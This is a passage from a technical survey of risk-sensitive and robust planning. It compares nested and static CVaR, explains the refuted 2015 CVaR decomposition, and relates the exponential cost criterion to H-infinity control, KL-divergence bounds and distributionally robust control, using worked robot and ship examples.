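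A planner can also use the equivalence in the other direction, starting with a separate set of plausible transition probabilities for each state and action. Minimising the worst expected cost over those sets is the same as minimising a nested coherent risk. Because the sets are separate, the risk level can vary with the state and action. It might be 0.9 where there are thousands of observations and 0.3 where there are ten. If the true probabilities lie in the set at every state and action, the policy's true expected cost is at most its nested risk.

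Rectangularity assumes that errors in different states are unrelated. In stock control, for example, high demand is costly when the shelves are nearly empty, and low demand is costly when they are full. A rectangular set allows demand to be above the estimate when shelves are nearly empty and below it when they are full, although a single estimate of average demand cannot be both too low and too high. The resulting policy guards against a combination of errors that the planner may consider impossible. Ruling out that combination requires linking the errors across states, but Chow and colleagues point out that robust MDPs without rectangularity are NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them is unlikely to exist.

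### Static CVaR as a budget for errors

Chow and colleagues found the corresponding result for static CVaR. For each step t, let δₜ be the ratio of the alternative transition probability to the nominal one. Then the CVaR at level α of the total cost equals the largest expected total cost over all alternative models that satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α on every possible trajectory.

The ratios along a trajectory multiply to give the ratio for the whole trajectory, so any model that satisfies the condition belongs to the CVaR envelope over trajectories. Conversely, any reweighting of the trajectories factors into conditional probabilities, one for each step.

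The product of the ratios over the whole trajectory can therefore be at most 1/α. At level 0.2, the alternative model may make one transition five times as likely and leave the others unchanged, or spread smaller changes over several steps. Nested CVaR at the same level allows a factor of five at every step, so after ten steps the product may be as high as 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

The ratios must be allowed to depend on the history. Chow and colleagues write each one as a function of the current and previous states only, which is sufficient only if the state already records whatever matters about past costs. Even a very simple problem can require the ratios to depend on history.

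### A ten-step comparison

Suppose a robot takes ten steps. On each step, it slips with nominal probability 0.05, independently of the other steps, and every slip costs 1. The robot makes no decisions, so the choice between applying the criterion at each step and applying it to the whole trajectory affects only the valuation.

The expected number of slips under the nominal model is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Nested CVaR at level 0.2 raises the slip probability to 0.25 on every step, so the expected number rises to 2.5. Static CVaR at the same level averages over the worst fifth of trajectories. Trajectories with two or more slips have probability 0.086, so those with exactly one slip make up the other 0.114. The mean number of slips in this worst fifth is about 1.49.

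| | Nominal model | Worst case for static CVaR | Worst case for nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected slips | 0.5 | 1.49 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one slip | 0.40 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Chance of five or more slips | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.078 |

The last row shows why nesting is so cautious. Five slips in ten steps are very unlikely under the nominal model. Static CVaR can make them five times as likely, but nested CVaR makes them more than a thousand times as likely because it shifts probability toward the worst outcomes at every step.

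However, the worst-case model for static CVaR is hard to believe as a description of real ground. If we treat all one-slip trajectories alike, the slip probability is 0.149 at the first step. Once the robot has slipped twice, the budget has run out and the probability returns to the nominal 0.05. If the robot has not slipped in the first five steps, the probability rises to about 0.25 at the sixth. If it has not slipped in the first nine, a slip at the tenth is certain, which is 20 times the nominal probability. This increase fits within the budget because each slip-free step was less likely than in the nominal model and so left more of the budget for later steps. Static CVaR allows such models because it limits only the probability of the trajectory as a whole.

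A more ordinary error is that the ground is more slippery than the planner thought, by the same amount at every step. If the true slip probability is 0.25, the expected number of slips is 2.5. This is exactly the nested value and well above the static one. The gap widens as the task gets longer:

| Steps | Expected slips, nominal | Static CVaR at level 0.2 | Nested CVaR at level 0.2 | Constant slip probability that would produce the static value |
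|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 5 | 8.2 | 25 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 60 | 250 | 0.060 |

Over many steps, luck averages out, so even the worst fifth of trajectories is close to the mean, but an error in the slip probability does not average out. The catalogue company with its million customers is in the same position, so a static criterion at an ordinary level would add little protection against the error that matters most to it. The common complaint that nested risk is too conservative is fair if the planner trusts the slip probability and dislikes bad luck, or expects the model to fail only occasionally, but it is less fair if the probability may be five times too low at every step.

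Some criteria fall between these extremes. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a robust MDP in which the transition probabilities can depart from their nominal values only a limited number of times along a trajectory, on the reasoning that repeated departures are unlikely. If the robot's slip probability can rise to 0.25 on at most five of the ten steps, the worst-case expected number of slips is 1.5, almost the same as for static CVaR. Grand-Clément shows how to solve such problems by adding the number of departures so far to the state. This requires a planner that knows when a departure has occurred. Grand-Clément calls this requirement an important limitation of a wider class of models that includes this one, since a planner ordinarily observes only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it.

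### Carrying the running cost in the state

Static CVaR is harder to minimise than nested CVaR because the best action can depend on the costs so far. A robot that has already incurred high costs may end up in the worst fifth of trajectories whatever it does, while a robot in the same place with low costs so far may still be able to avoid that.

A reliable method starts from another formula for CVaR:

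CVaR(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[max(Z − w, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold w, this is an ordinary expected-cost problem in which only the part of the total cost above w counts. The planner includes the cost so far in the state, solves the problem by the usual recursion, and then searches for the best w. Bäuerle and Ott developed this approach in 2011.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simple version for any risk measure of the form min over w of E[f_w(Z)]. When the running cost is y and the next cost is c, they set the cost of that step to f_w(y + c) − f_w(y). These step costs add up to f_w(Z) minus a constant, so the standard theory applies, and an optimal policy needs no randomisation and depends on the history only through the running cost. The method also works for many other coherent measures whose envelopes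 limit a divergence from the nominal model.

Applying the criterion to the whole trajectory requires a larger state, because the state must include the running cost. In the ten-step example, the running cost has only eleven possible values. With arbitrary costs, the number of possible totals can multiply at every step, so in practice the planner has to round them. The planner also has to search over w, which adds computation, and solve the problem again for each new level α. If it has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, it also needs more data. In Chávez and Li's general bound, the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and, for CVaR, with the square of 1/α.

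### The error in the 2015 algorithm

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid the running cost by adding the current risk level to the state instead. This is attractive because a level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running cost may have no limit. They started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, which holds for any fixed policy:

The CVaR at level y of the cost from x equals the maximum over ξ of Σ P(x′|x, a) ξ(x′) × (CVaR at level yξ(x′) of the cost from x′).

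Here ξ(x′) is the ratio of the alternative probability to the nominal one. It can be at most 1/y, and its average under the nominal probabilities must be 1. The level y indicates how much of the budget remains. In the ten-step example, it starts at 0.2, rises to 0.60 if the robot slips on the first step, and reaches 1 after a second slip, when no budget remains.

Chow and colleagues looked for the best policy by letting the planner choose the best action for every combination of state and level. They computed values on a grid of levels, interpolated between them, and bounded the resulting error. They presented a proof that the method converges to the optimal policy as the grid gets finer. One run would supply policies for all levels. Several later papers adopted the method, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

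The proof was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can miss the optimum no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has a single decision. We restate it in costs and add 100 to each so that none is negative. A robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In room 1 it can either accept a certain cost of 100 or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. In room 2 it incurs a cost of 90.

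The planner uses CVaR at level 0.5. If the robot plays safe in room 1, every outcome in the worst half has a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 100. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 150s, with probability 0.2, and enough of the 90s to make up the other 0.3. The CVaR is then (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114, so the robot should play safe.

Let ζ be the probability of room 1 in the alternative model, which makes the level in room 1 also ζ. The decomposition gives a value of 90 + 10ζ for playing safe, and the smaller of 90 + 60ζ and 150 − 90ζ for gambling. The correct calculation finds the largest value for each policy, which is 100 at ζ = 1 for playing safe and 114 at ζ = 0.4 for gambling, and then takes the smaller of the two. The algorithm instead takes the smaller of the two policies' values at each ζ and then the largest of these, which is 96 at ζ = 0.6. No policy has a CVaR that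 low. The two actions also tie at ζ = 0.6, and if the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing the gamble, the robot gets a CVaR of 114.

The algorithm in effect lets the robot choose its action after seeing which alternative model it faces, but a real robot has to choose without knowing. Exchanging a minimum and a maximum is valid only if the problem has a saddle point, which Chow and colleagues had assumed. Without one, the algorithm's value for the optimal policy is too low, so a cautious planner would underestimate the policy's risk.

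The flaw affects the search for a policy but not the evaluation of one whose actions are fixed in advance, because evaluation involves only the maximum. Methods that carry the running cost are also unaffected. Hau and colleagues found that a similar decomposition for EVaR, published in 2022, failed even for evaluation. They corrected it for evaluation, but it still fails for optimisation. For value-at-risk, a decomposition by levels finds the optimal policy because, in terms of costs, it takes a minimum over the possible splits of the level, which can be swapped with the minimum over policies. This is little help here because value-at-risk is not a worst case over models.

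Godbout and Durand (2025) explained the failure in more detail in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. When the policy depends on the level, the true worst-case reweighting of trajectories may require one level in a state, while the action the policy took there may require another. If no assignment of levels satisfies both, the algorithm's recursion misses the true worst case and gives a value that is too favourable.

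They also proved that no repair could produce one policy that is optimal for every starting level. In their example, a state offers three actions. The boldest is best for starting levels above 0.6875, the most cautious for those below 0.375, and the third for those in between. But the optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach this state with a current level of 0.5, and each takes a different action there. A rule based only on the state and the current level can't select all three. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. For risk shaping, this means that a designer who wants to compare several levels has to solve the problem again for each one.

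The budget theorem does not depend on the faulty step. Chow and colleagues' test of model error also remains informative, because it shows how particular policies performed, whether or not they were optimal. They simulated a vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1 and goes astray with probability 0.05, and hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the trip. They computed one policy for expected cost and one for CVaR at level 0.11 on the original map. They then made 20 altered maps, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. The expected-cost policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was 18.9, about 4% higher than the expected-cost policy's 18.1.

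The theorem doesn't explain this impressive difference. If an obstacle moves onto a cell that was free, the original map gives a collision there zero probability, and multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero. The CVaR policy probably did well because it kept farther from obstacles. Minimising expected cost with a higher collision penalty might have had a similar effect, but Chow and colleagues reported no comparison with that method or with nested CVaR.

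### Time consistency

The two-room problem also shows that a planner who uses static CVaR may abandon a plan halfway through. At a level of 0.7, before the start, playing safe in room 1 has a CVaR of 97.1 and gambling has a CVaR of 107.1, so the plan is to play safe. If the robot then reaches room 1 and applies the same criterion to what remains, playing safe has a CVaR of 100 and gambling has a CVaR of 60/0.7 = 85.7. It now prefers to gamble, even though the planner had foreseen that it might reach room 1.

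A criterion is time consistent if it never leads to such reversals. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the property by comparing two streams of costs. If both have the same cost today, and the first is no riskier than the second from tomorrow onwards in every situation, then the first must also be no riskier when the whole stream is assessed today. Nested measures satisfy this condition as long as the measure for each step is monotone.

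Time consistency does not imply greater caution. The gambling policy has a nested CVaR of 88.8 at level 0.7, lower than its static CVaR of 107.1 and lower than the nested CVaR of 97.1 for playing safe.

Nested CVaR therefore chooses the gamble from the start. The static criterion is more cautious here because its worst case makes room 1 less likely, which allows it to multiply the gamble's probability of failure by 2.5, making failure certain. Nested CVaR can multiply that probability by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

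A planner can follow a static plan by retaining the threshold w. At level 0.7, the best threshold is 90. In room 1, the safe action exceeds it by 10, while the gamble exceeds it by 24 on average, so the robot still chooses the safe action. The reversal happens only if the planner discards the threshold and applies CVaR again.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, studied risk measures that are monotone and translation invariant, and that assign a positive risk to any loss with a positive probability. They proved that such a measure can be both law-invariant and time consistent only if it belongs to the entropic family, (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], including its limits. The limits are the expected cost at θ = 0 and the worst case at infinity. These are the only coherent members of the family, which rules out CVaR at any level strictly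 between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with a small bet that wins or loses ε with equal probability, plus a fixed payment that makes its risk exactly zero. For some value of θ, the entropic measure also assigns this bet zero risk. Time consistency then implies that a long series of such bets has zero risk, even if the player decides when to stop based on the results so far. With a suitable stopping rule, the series can approximate almost any distribution of costs. Because the measure is law-invariant, it must agree with the entropic measure on that distribution, and the match becomes exact as ε shrinks.

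The theorem does not apply to nested CVaR because nested CVaR is not law-invariant. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the value of a nested measure can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, which makes it harder to interpret. The value can also depend on when uncertainty resolves. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs with probability 0.04. If a single draw decides it, CVaR at level 0.2 is 0.2. If the cost instead requires two successive events, each with probability 0.2, the distribution of the total cost is the same, but nested CVaR treats both events as certain and gives 1.

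For the same reason, a level chosen for one time step length can't be carried over to another. If a cost over an hour is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its CVaR at level 0.2 is 1.4 above the mean. If the planner models the same hour as sixty independent one-minute steps and keeps the level at 0.2, the nested CVaR is about 10.8 above the mean.

### What the designer gives up

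A risk measure between the expected cost and the worst case cannot be coherent, law invariant and time consistent all at once. The entropic measure is not coherent, so how cautious it is depends on the units and the size of the stakes. Static CVaR is not time consistent, and the planner must add the running cost to the state. Nested CVaR is not law invariant, but it lets the planner use the original states and an ordinary recursion.

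*Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) describes nested CVaR as an inaccurate and hard-to-interpret approximation to static CVaR. That is a good reason to avoid it if the aim is to limit the worst fifth of total costs. But if the aim is to guard against model error, law invariance is not obviously worth keeping, because it prevented CVaR from distinguishing the well-recorded bridge closures from the poorly recorded slips. A nested measure can distinguish them by using a separate envelope for each state and action, and those envelopes can be interpreted directly as limits on errors in the transition probabilities.

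Weaker forms of time consistency allow more risk measures. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Weber that, under one such form, law-invariant convex measures must be shortfall risk measures, a larger family than the entropic one. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts instead with a policy that uses only the current state and the time, and that no other policy uniformly improves on. It then constructs risk measures for the individual steps under which that policy is time consistent. Many different policies can be made time consistent this way, so time consistency gives a designer little help in deciding which model errors to guard against.

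## The exponential cost criterion and robust control

The entropic risk measure is the oldest example of a risk criterion that guards against model error. Control engineers began to minimise it in the early 1970s to penalise variability in cost. In the late 1980s they found that the resulting controllers also solve a problem in robust control, a field that worked without probabilities. The connection follows from an inequality that applies well beyond control systems.

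### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Suppose a ship has to keep to a straight track. Let x be its distance from the track, u a steering correction and w a random push from the sea, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The next distance is

x′ = bx + u + w.

Under the nominal model b = 1, so a deviation x persists until somebody corrects it. Each step costs x² + u². The policy with the lowest expected cost corrects in proportion to the deviation, u = −gx, with a gain g of 0.618. Its long-run average cost is 1.62 per step. The best gain would be the same if the noise were larger. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, because the planner can find the policy as if there were no noise.

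Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the expected total cost with the expected exponential of the total cost. Minimising E[exp(θZ)] is the same as minimising the entropic risk (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)]. For small θ, this is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Jacobson showed that the best correction is still proportional to the state, but that it now depends on the noise. For the ship, the best gain is

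g = ½(√(1 + 4/(1 − 2θ)) − 1),

and if the noise has variance σ², θσ² takes the place of θ. The gain is 0.725 at θ = 0.1 and 0.884 at θ = 0.2. Jacobson also noticed that the same controllers solve certain deterministic games, in which a second player chooses the pushes. Whittle extended the theory in 1981 to planners who see only noisy measurements of the state.

### The link to H-infinity control

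H-infinity control, which Zames introduced in 1981, assumes nothing about the probabilities of disturbances. *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000) explains that engineers adopted this approach because every model omits some dynamics and gets some distributions wrong. They gave up optimality under one model in exchange for acceptable behaviour under many.

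The method limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares, and the H∞ norm is the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. If the ship's output is the pair (x, u), its energy is the total cost, and the squared norm is the highest cost that a unit of disturbance energy can cause. The worst disturbance for the ship is a steady push. With a gain of g, a constant push of 1 holds the ship 1/g from the track, at a cost of 1 + 1/g² per step. The squared norm is therefore 3.62 for the ordinary controller, which has a gain of 0.618. The lowest value for any gain is 2, reached with a gain of 1, which corrects the whole deviation at once.

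Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that among the controllers that satisfy a given limit on the H∞ norm, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is optimal for the exponential criterion. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, restate Glover and Doyle's related result that a controller's exponential cost is finite exactly when the controller keeps the system stable and the squared H∞ norm is below 1/(2θ). The ship's ordinary controller therefore has a finite exponential cost only for θ below 0.138, and no controller has a finite exponential cost for θ of 0.25 or more.

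Minimising the exponential criterion therefore also limits how much the system amplifies disturbances. This protects against model error through the small-gain theorem. If an error feeds the output back into the system as an extra disturbance, the system remains stable when the gain of the error times the gain of the controlled system is below 1. If the true value of b is 1 + δ, the error acts like an extra push of δx on the ship from the sea, with energy at most δ² times the cost. Since the squared norm is below 1/(2θ), the ship remains stable for any δ up to √(2θ), which is 0.63 when θ = 0.2. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use this argument to justify the exponential criterion for controllers trained in a simulator that differs from the real system.

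The next table gives the ship's long-run average cost when the planner assumes b = 1 and the true value may be different.

| θ | Gain | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 | b = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected cost) | 0.618 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 6.22 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 3.82 | 31.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.884 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 2.87 | 5.32 |
| approaching 0.25 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.92 |

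Setting θ = 0.1 raises the cost by only 2% if the model is right, and cuts it by more than a third if b is 1.5. With θ = 0.2, the increase when the model is right is 12%. Neither setting helps if b is lower than the model assumes. When b is 0.5, for example, deviations shrink by themselves and the cautious controllers steer too much.

### A bound on the true expected cost

The protection does not depend on linear systems or normal noise. Let P be the nominal model, Q the true one and Z any cost. Then, for every θ > 0,

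E_Q[Z] ≤ (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θZ)] + KL(Q‖P)/θ.

This bound follows from the penalty form of the entropic measure, which is the largest value of E_q[Z] − KL(q‖P)/θ over all models q. The measure is therefore at least E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/θ, where Q is the true model, and adding KL(Q‖P)/θ to both sides gives the result.

The true expected cost is thus at most the sum of a term the planner can compute from the nominal model and a penalty for the distance between the models. Dupuis and colleagues stress that the left-hand side is an ordinary expected cost, so the result is useful even to a planner who does not mind noise. The planner does not have to list the models it considers possible, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the model error grows. In *Robustness and risk-sensitive filtering*, Boel, James and Petersen proved a bound of the same form for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements.

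If the robot that makes ten steps has a nominal slip probability of 0.05 but a true one of 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.225 per step and 2.25 in total, and the true expected number of slips is 2.5. At θ = 1 the entropic risk is 0.82, and the bound is 0.82 + 2.25 = 3.07. At θ = 1.85 the bound is exactly 2.5, because the worst-case model for that θ has a slip probability of 0.25. At θ = 0.1 the bound is 23, which is useless because the robot can't slip more than ten times. A small θ therefore gives little protection against large errors, but raising θ too far loosens the bound for small errors.

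For the ship, the bound limits the average cost as well as guaranteeing stability. An additional push of δx shifts the mean of the noise by δx. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, shows that shifting the mean of a normal variable with unit variance by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so the divergence here is δ²x²/2 per step. At θ = 0.2 the entropic risk is 3.50 per step. If δ is 0.5, the average cost is therefore at most 3.50 + 0.625E[x²]. With a gain of 0.884, the average cost also equals 1.78E[x²], so it can't exceed 5.4. The actual average cost is 2.87. The same calculation gives a finite bound for any δ up to 0.84, and the ship becomes unstable at 0.884. Dupuis and colleagues prove a general version for nonlinear systems in continuous time. They assume that the error in the system's drift, its average rate of movement, grows at most in proportion to the state.

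The bound gives no guarantee if either term on the right is infinite. The divergence is infinite if the true process can produce an event that the nominal model rules out. Dupuis and colleagues point out that it is also infinite between two diffusions (continuous processes driven by normal noise) if the size of their noise differs at all. Suppose we approximate an hour by independent steps and the true standard deviation is 10% above the nominal one. The divergence is 0.0097 per step, so the total is 0.58 with one-minute steps, 35 with one-second steps, and infinite in the limit. An error in the drift has the same total divergence however finely we divide the hour. This is a serious gap because engineers often find the size of the noise hard to estimate. Dupuis and colleagues' remedy is to plan with a nominal model that is not a diffusion.

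The guarantee also covers only the expected cost under the true model, but a planner may want to know how far the chance of a disaster could exceed its probability under the nominal model. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2015) bounds such quantities using the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence is a related family of measures that can give more weight to the tails.

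### The breakdown point

The entropic risk itself can be infinite. Suppose the cost is cw², where w is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². A short integral gives

(1/θ) log E[exp(θcw²)] = −(1/(2θ)) log(1 − 2θcσ²),

which goes to infinity as θ approaches 1/(2cσ²). Whittle named this point neurotic breakdown.

The penalty form explains this breakdown. The worst-case model for this cost is a normal distribution whose variance is larger than the nominal one by a factor r. Its expected cost is cσ²r, and the penalty is (r − 1 − log r)/(2θ). For large r, both grow in proportion to r, at rates of cσ² and 1/(2θ). While θ is below the breakdown point, the penalty grows faster, so an imagined opponent who picks the model to maximize expected cost minus the penalty chooses r = 1/(1 − 2θcσ²). Above the breakdown point, increasing the variance always adds more to the expected cost than to the penalty,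 so the opponent increases it without limit.

The breakdown point therefore limits how much mistrust of the model the planner can build into the criterion for a given problem. Past it, the planner takes seriously models so bad that the action being evaluated has an infinite value. If this is true of every action, the criterion can't rank them. The criterion is of doubtful use even slightly below the breakdown point. With c and σ² both 1, breakdown occurs at θ = 0.5. At θ = 0.25, the worst-case variance is 2 and the entropic risk is 1.39. At θ = 0.49, the entropic risk is still only 3.99, but the worst-case variance is 50, which few planners would regard as a plausible error.

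With many sources of noise, the combination of disturbances that adds most to the cost determines the breakdown point. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) expresses this point through the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that relates the disturbances to the cost. If the ship drifts without steering and the cost is the sum of x² over the voyage, pushes in the same direction build up, and the breakdown point falls from θ = 0.5 for one step to 0.011 for ten and 0.00012 for a hundred. With steering, the criterion is finite for any θ below 0.25, however long the voyage. Feedback corrects the effects of an error before they accumulate, so the planner can allow for more model error.

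Breakdown also depends on the tails of the nominal model. If costs cannot exceed some maximum, there is no breakdown, and the criterion approaches the worst possible cost as θ grows. If the cost has a Pareto tail, the entropic risk is infinite at every positive θ, but CVaR remains usable if the mean is finite.

### The penalty at each step of an MDP

In an MDP with a finite number of steps and no discounting, the exponential criterion leads to the recursion

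V(x) = min over a of { C(x, a) + (1/θ) log Σ P(x′|x, a) exp(θV(x′)) }.

Osogami replaced the logarithm at each step with its penalty form and proved that minimising the exponential criterion is equivalent to

min over policies, max over p of { E_p[Σ C(x_t, a_t)] − (1/θ) E_p[Σ KL(p(·|x_t, a_t)‖P(·|x_t, a_t))] }.

The opponent may choose any transition probabilities at any step but incurs a penalty for each departure from the nominal ones, so the policy solves a robust MDP with penalties in place of an uncertainty set. A similar theorem covers random immediate costs, with a further penalty for changing their probabilities. Osogami's paper, which writes θ as γ, prints the weight on the divergence as γ when it should be 1/γ. This must be a misprint, because in the limit θ = 0 the criterion is the expected cost, which requires an infinite penalty for departures, and the printed formula would make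 that penalty zero. Grand-Clément gives the weight correctly.

The equivalence holds because the KL divergence between two distributions of whole trajectories equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. For the robot with θ = 1.85, the worst-case slip probability is 0.25 at every step, whatever has happened before. It is still 0.25 with 1,000 steps, so the exponential criterion's protection against model error, unlike static CVaR's, doesn't weaken as tasks get longer.

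Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen, in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, find that the worst case in related control problems is equivalent to a change in the nominal system's parameters. Likewise, the worst-case model for the ship at θ = 0.2 is an ordinary ship with b = 1.35 and a noise variance of 4.06. An engineer can judge whether those values are plausible.

If the planner applies the exponential criterion to the total discounted cost, later costs shrink but the penalties for later departures from the model do not, so the opponent departs less and less from the model and the policy becomes less cautious with time. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, instead apply the risk measure at every step, which discounts the penalties along with the costs. They prove that the resulting problem has an optimal policy that does not change over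 time, and that the worst-case transition probabilities do not change either. They recommend penalties for planners who have no explicit uncertainty set, but the planner still has to choose θ, which is no easier than choosing the size of a set.

### Penalty or constraint

A planner may prefer to set a maximum error directly, for example by considering every model whose KL divergence from the nominal model is at most d. The worst expected cost over these models is the EVaR at level α = e^(−d), which equals the minimum over θ > 0 of the bound with d in place of the divergence. To find the best policy, the planner therefore solves the exponential problem for a range of θ values, adds d/θ to each result and keeps the policy with the lowest total.

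Petersen works through an example in which the cost is w²/2, the noise is standard normal and d is 0.5. The nominal expected cost is 0.5 and the worst expected cost is 1.57. The best θ is 0.68, well below the breakdown point of 1, and the worst-case noise is normal with a variance of 3.15. If the planner is sure that the only possible error is a shift in the mean, the same limit on the divergence allows a shift of 1, and the worst expected cost is 1. The KL constraint is convenient, but for a planner who knows this, it gives a worst expected cost that is 57% too high.

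*Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) applied such constraints to control problems. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence. In the version Petersen describes, the allowance is a constant plus the expected energy of a signal the designer chooses, such as the steering effort, so it suits errors whose effects grow with that signal. If a rudder is 20% weaker than the model assumes, for instance, a large correction produces a larger error than a small one. The designer adds the signal's energy to the exponent and otherwise solves a standard exponential problem, even if the controller has only noisy measurements.

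Petersen tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables over 500 steps, with an unknown parameter between −1 and 1. The best value of 1/θ was 1.17. The ordinary controller did slightly better than the robust one when the parameter was 0, as in the nominal model, but the robust controller did much better over the whole range.

Economists know the two formulations through the work of Hansen and Sargent, who brought robust control into macroeconomics. In 2001 they distinguished multiplier preferences, which penalise the divergence, from constraint preferences, which limit it. Their θ, the weight on the penalty, is the reciprocal of the θ used here. For any one problem, a suitable penalty gives the same decision as a given constraint, but the matching penalty changes from problem to problem. If the cost in Petersen's example were ten times as large, the constraint would still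 give a worst-case variance of 3.15, but the matching θ would fall from 0.68 to 0.068. A planner who kept θ at 0.68 would be far beyond the new breakdown point of 0.1.

The formulations also differ over long tasks. A divergence limit of 1.61 for the whole task corresponds to EVaR at level 0.2. This limit permits a slip probability of about 0.21 over ten steps but only about 0.063 over 1,000, because the opponent must spread the same total divergence over more steps. With a fixed penalty, the worst-case probability does not fall as the task gets longer, and the total divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps. A penalty therefore suits an error that is present at every step, while a limit on total divergence suits an error that the planner believes to be limited over the whole trajectory.

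### Dislike of noise or doubt about the model

As with CVaR, a planner may adopt the exponential criterion because they dislike noise or because they doubt the model. Any given cost has the same value under both interpretations, so as long as the nominal model is fixed, the planner's choices between actions cannot show which interpretation is right.

Researchers in different fields interpret the exponential parameter differently. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) cites economic theory and treats it as a degree of risk aversion, presenting H-infinity control as a separate approach for planners who want to prepare for the worst case. Hansen and Sargent treat the same parameter as a measure of doubt about the model.

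*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows when we can distinguish the readings by observing choices. If all uncertainty comes from a single source, multiplier preferences are indistinguishable from ordinary expected utility with a more strongly curved utility function. We can distinguish the two if there is also a second source whose probabilities are beyond doubt. Suppose a cost of 100 depends on the toss of a fair coin, and another cost of 100 depends on an event to which the planner gives a probability of 0.5 on thin evidence. With θ = 0.01, someone who only dislikes noise values both at 62. Someone who only doubts the model values the coin toss at its mean of 50 and the other cost at 62. For a planner with both attitudes, the premium for the coin measures dislike of noise, and any further premium for the uncertain event measures doubt.

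New data should also affect only the doubter, but this test is less clear-cut than the coin test. The planner may also revise the nominal model, and someone may keep doubting a model for reasons that no amount of past data would remove.

A designer who has to choose one policy for one problem does not need to decide whether θ expresses doubt about the model or dislike of noise. Either way, the ship's gain at θ = 0.2 is 0.884 and the bound on the true expected cost holds. The reason for choosing θ matters when the designer learns more about b or decides how to spend money. If engineers measure b and find that it is 1 beyond reasonable doubt, a designer who chose θ = 0.2 out of doubt about b should go back to a gain of 0.618, which lowers the average cost from 1.81 to 1.62. A designer who chose it out of dislike of noise should keep the higher gain. The first designer would value a better estimate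 of b, while the second would rather pay for anything that calms the ship's motion.

A change in the noise is trickier, because the right response depends on what the designer is worried about. Jacobson's solution depends on θσ², so with θ fixed, rougher seas (a larger noise variance σ²) make the controller more cautious. That is reasonable if the designer dislikes noise, or fears errors that past data could not have revealed, because noise hides such errors (setting θ by detection error probabilities rests on the same idea). But if the doubt is about the ship's hull, and b could be as high as 1.5 in any weather, rough seas are no reason to change the gain. In that case the designer should reduce θ as the noise variance rises, so that θσ² stays the same.

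## Distributionally robust control and the errors a risk criterion misses

A planner who adopts a risk measure gets protection against some set of models as a by-product. Distributionally robust optimisation works in the opposite direction. The planner starts with an ambiguity set, which contains every probability distribution that the planner considers possible, and solves

min over decisions, max over q in the ambiguity set, of E_q[Z].

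According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), most researchers regard a 1958 paper by Scarf as the first in the field. Scarf considered a retailer who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Suppose these are 100 and 20, and the retailer stocks 120 units. If demand is normal, the average unmet demand is 1.7 units. Under the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it is 4.1.

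Distributionally robust control applies this idea to systems that evolve over time. Usually the uncertain distribution is the distribution of the disturbances, such as the force of the sea on the ship. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, treat the problem as a game in which an imagined opponent sees the state and the planner's action, then picks the distribution of the next disturbance from the ambiguity set.

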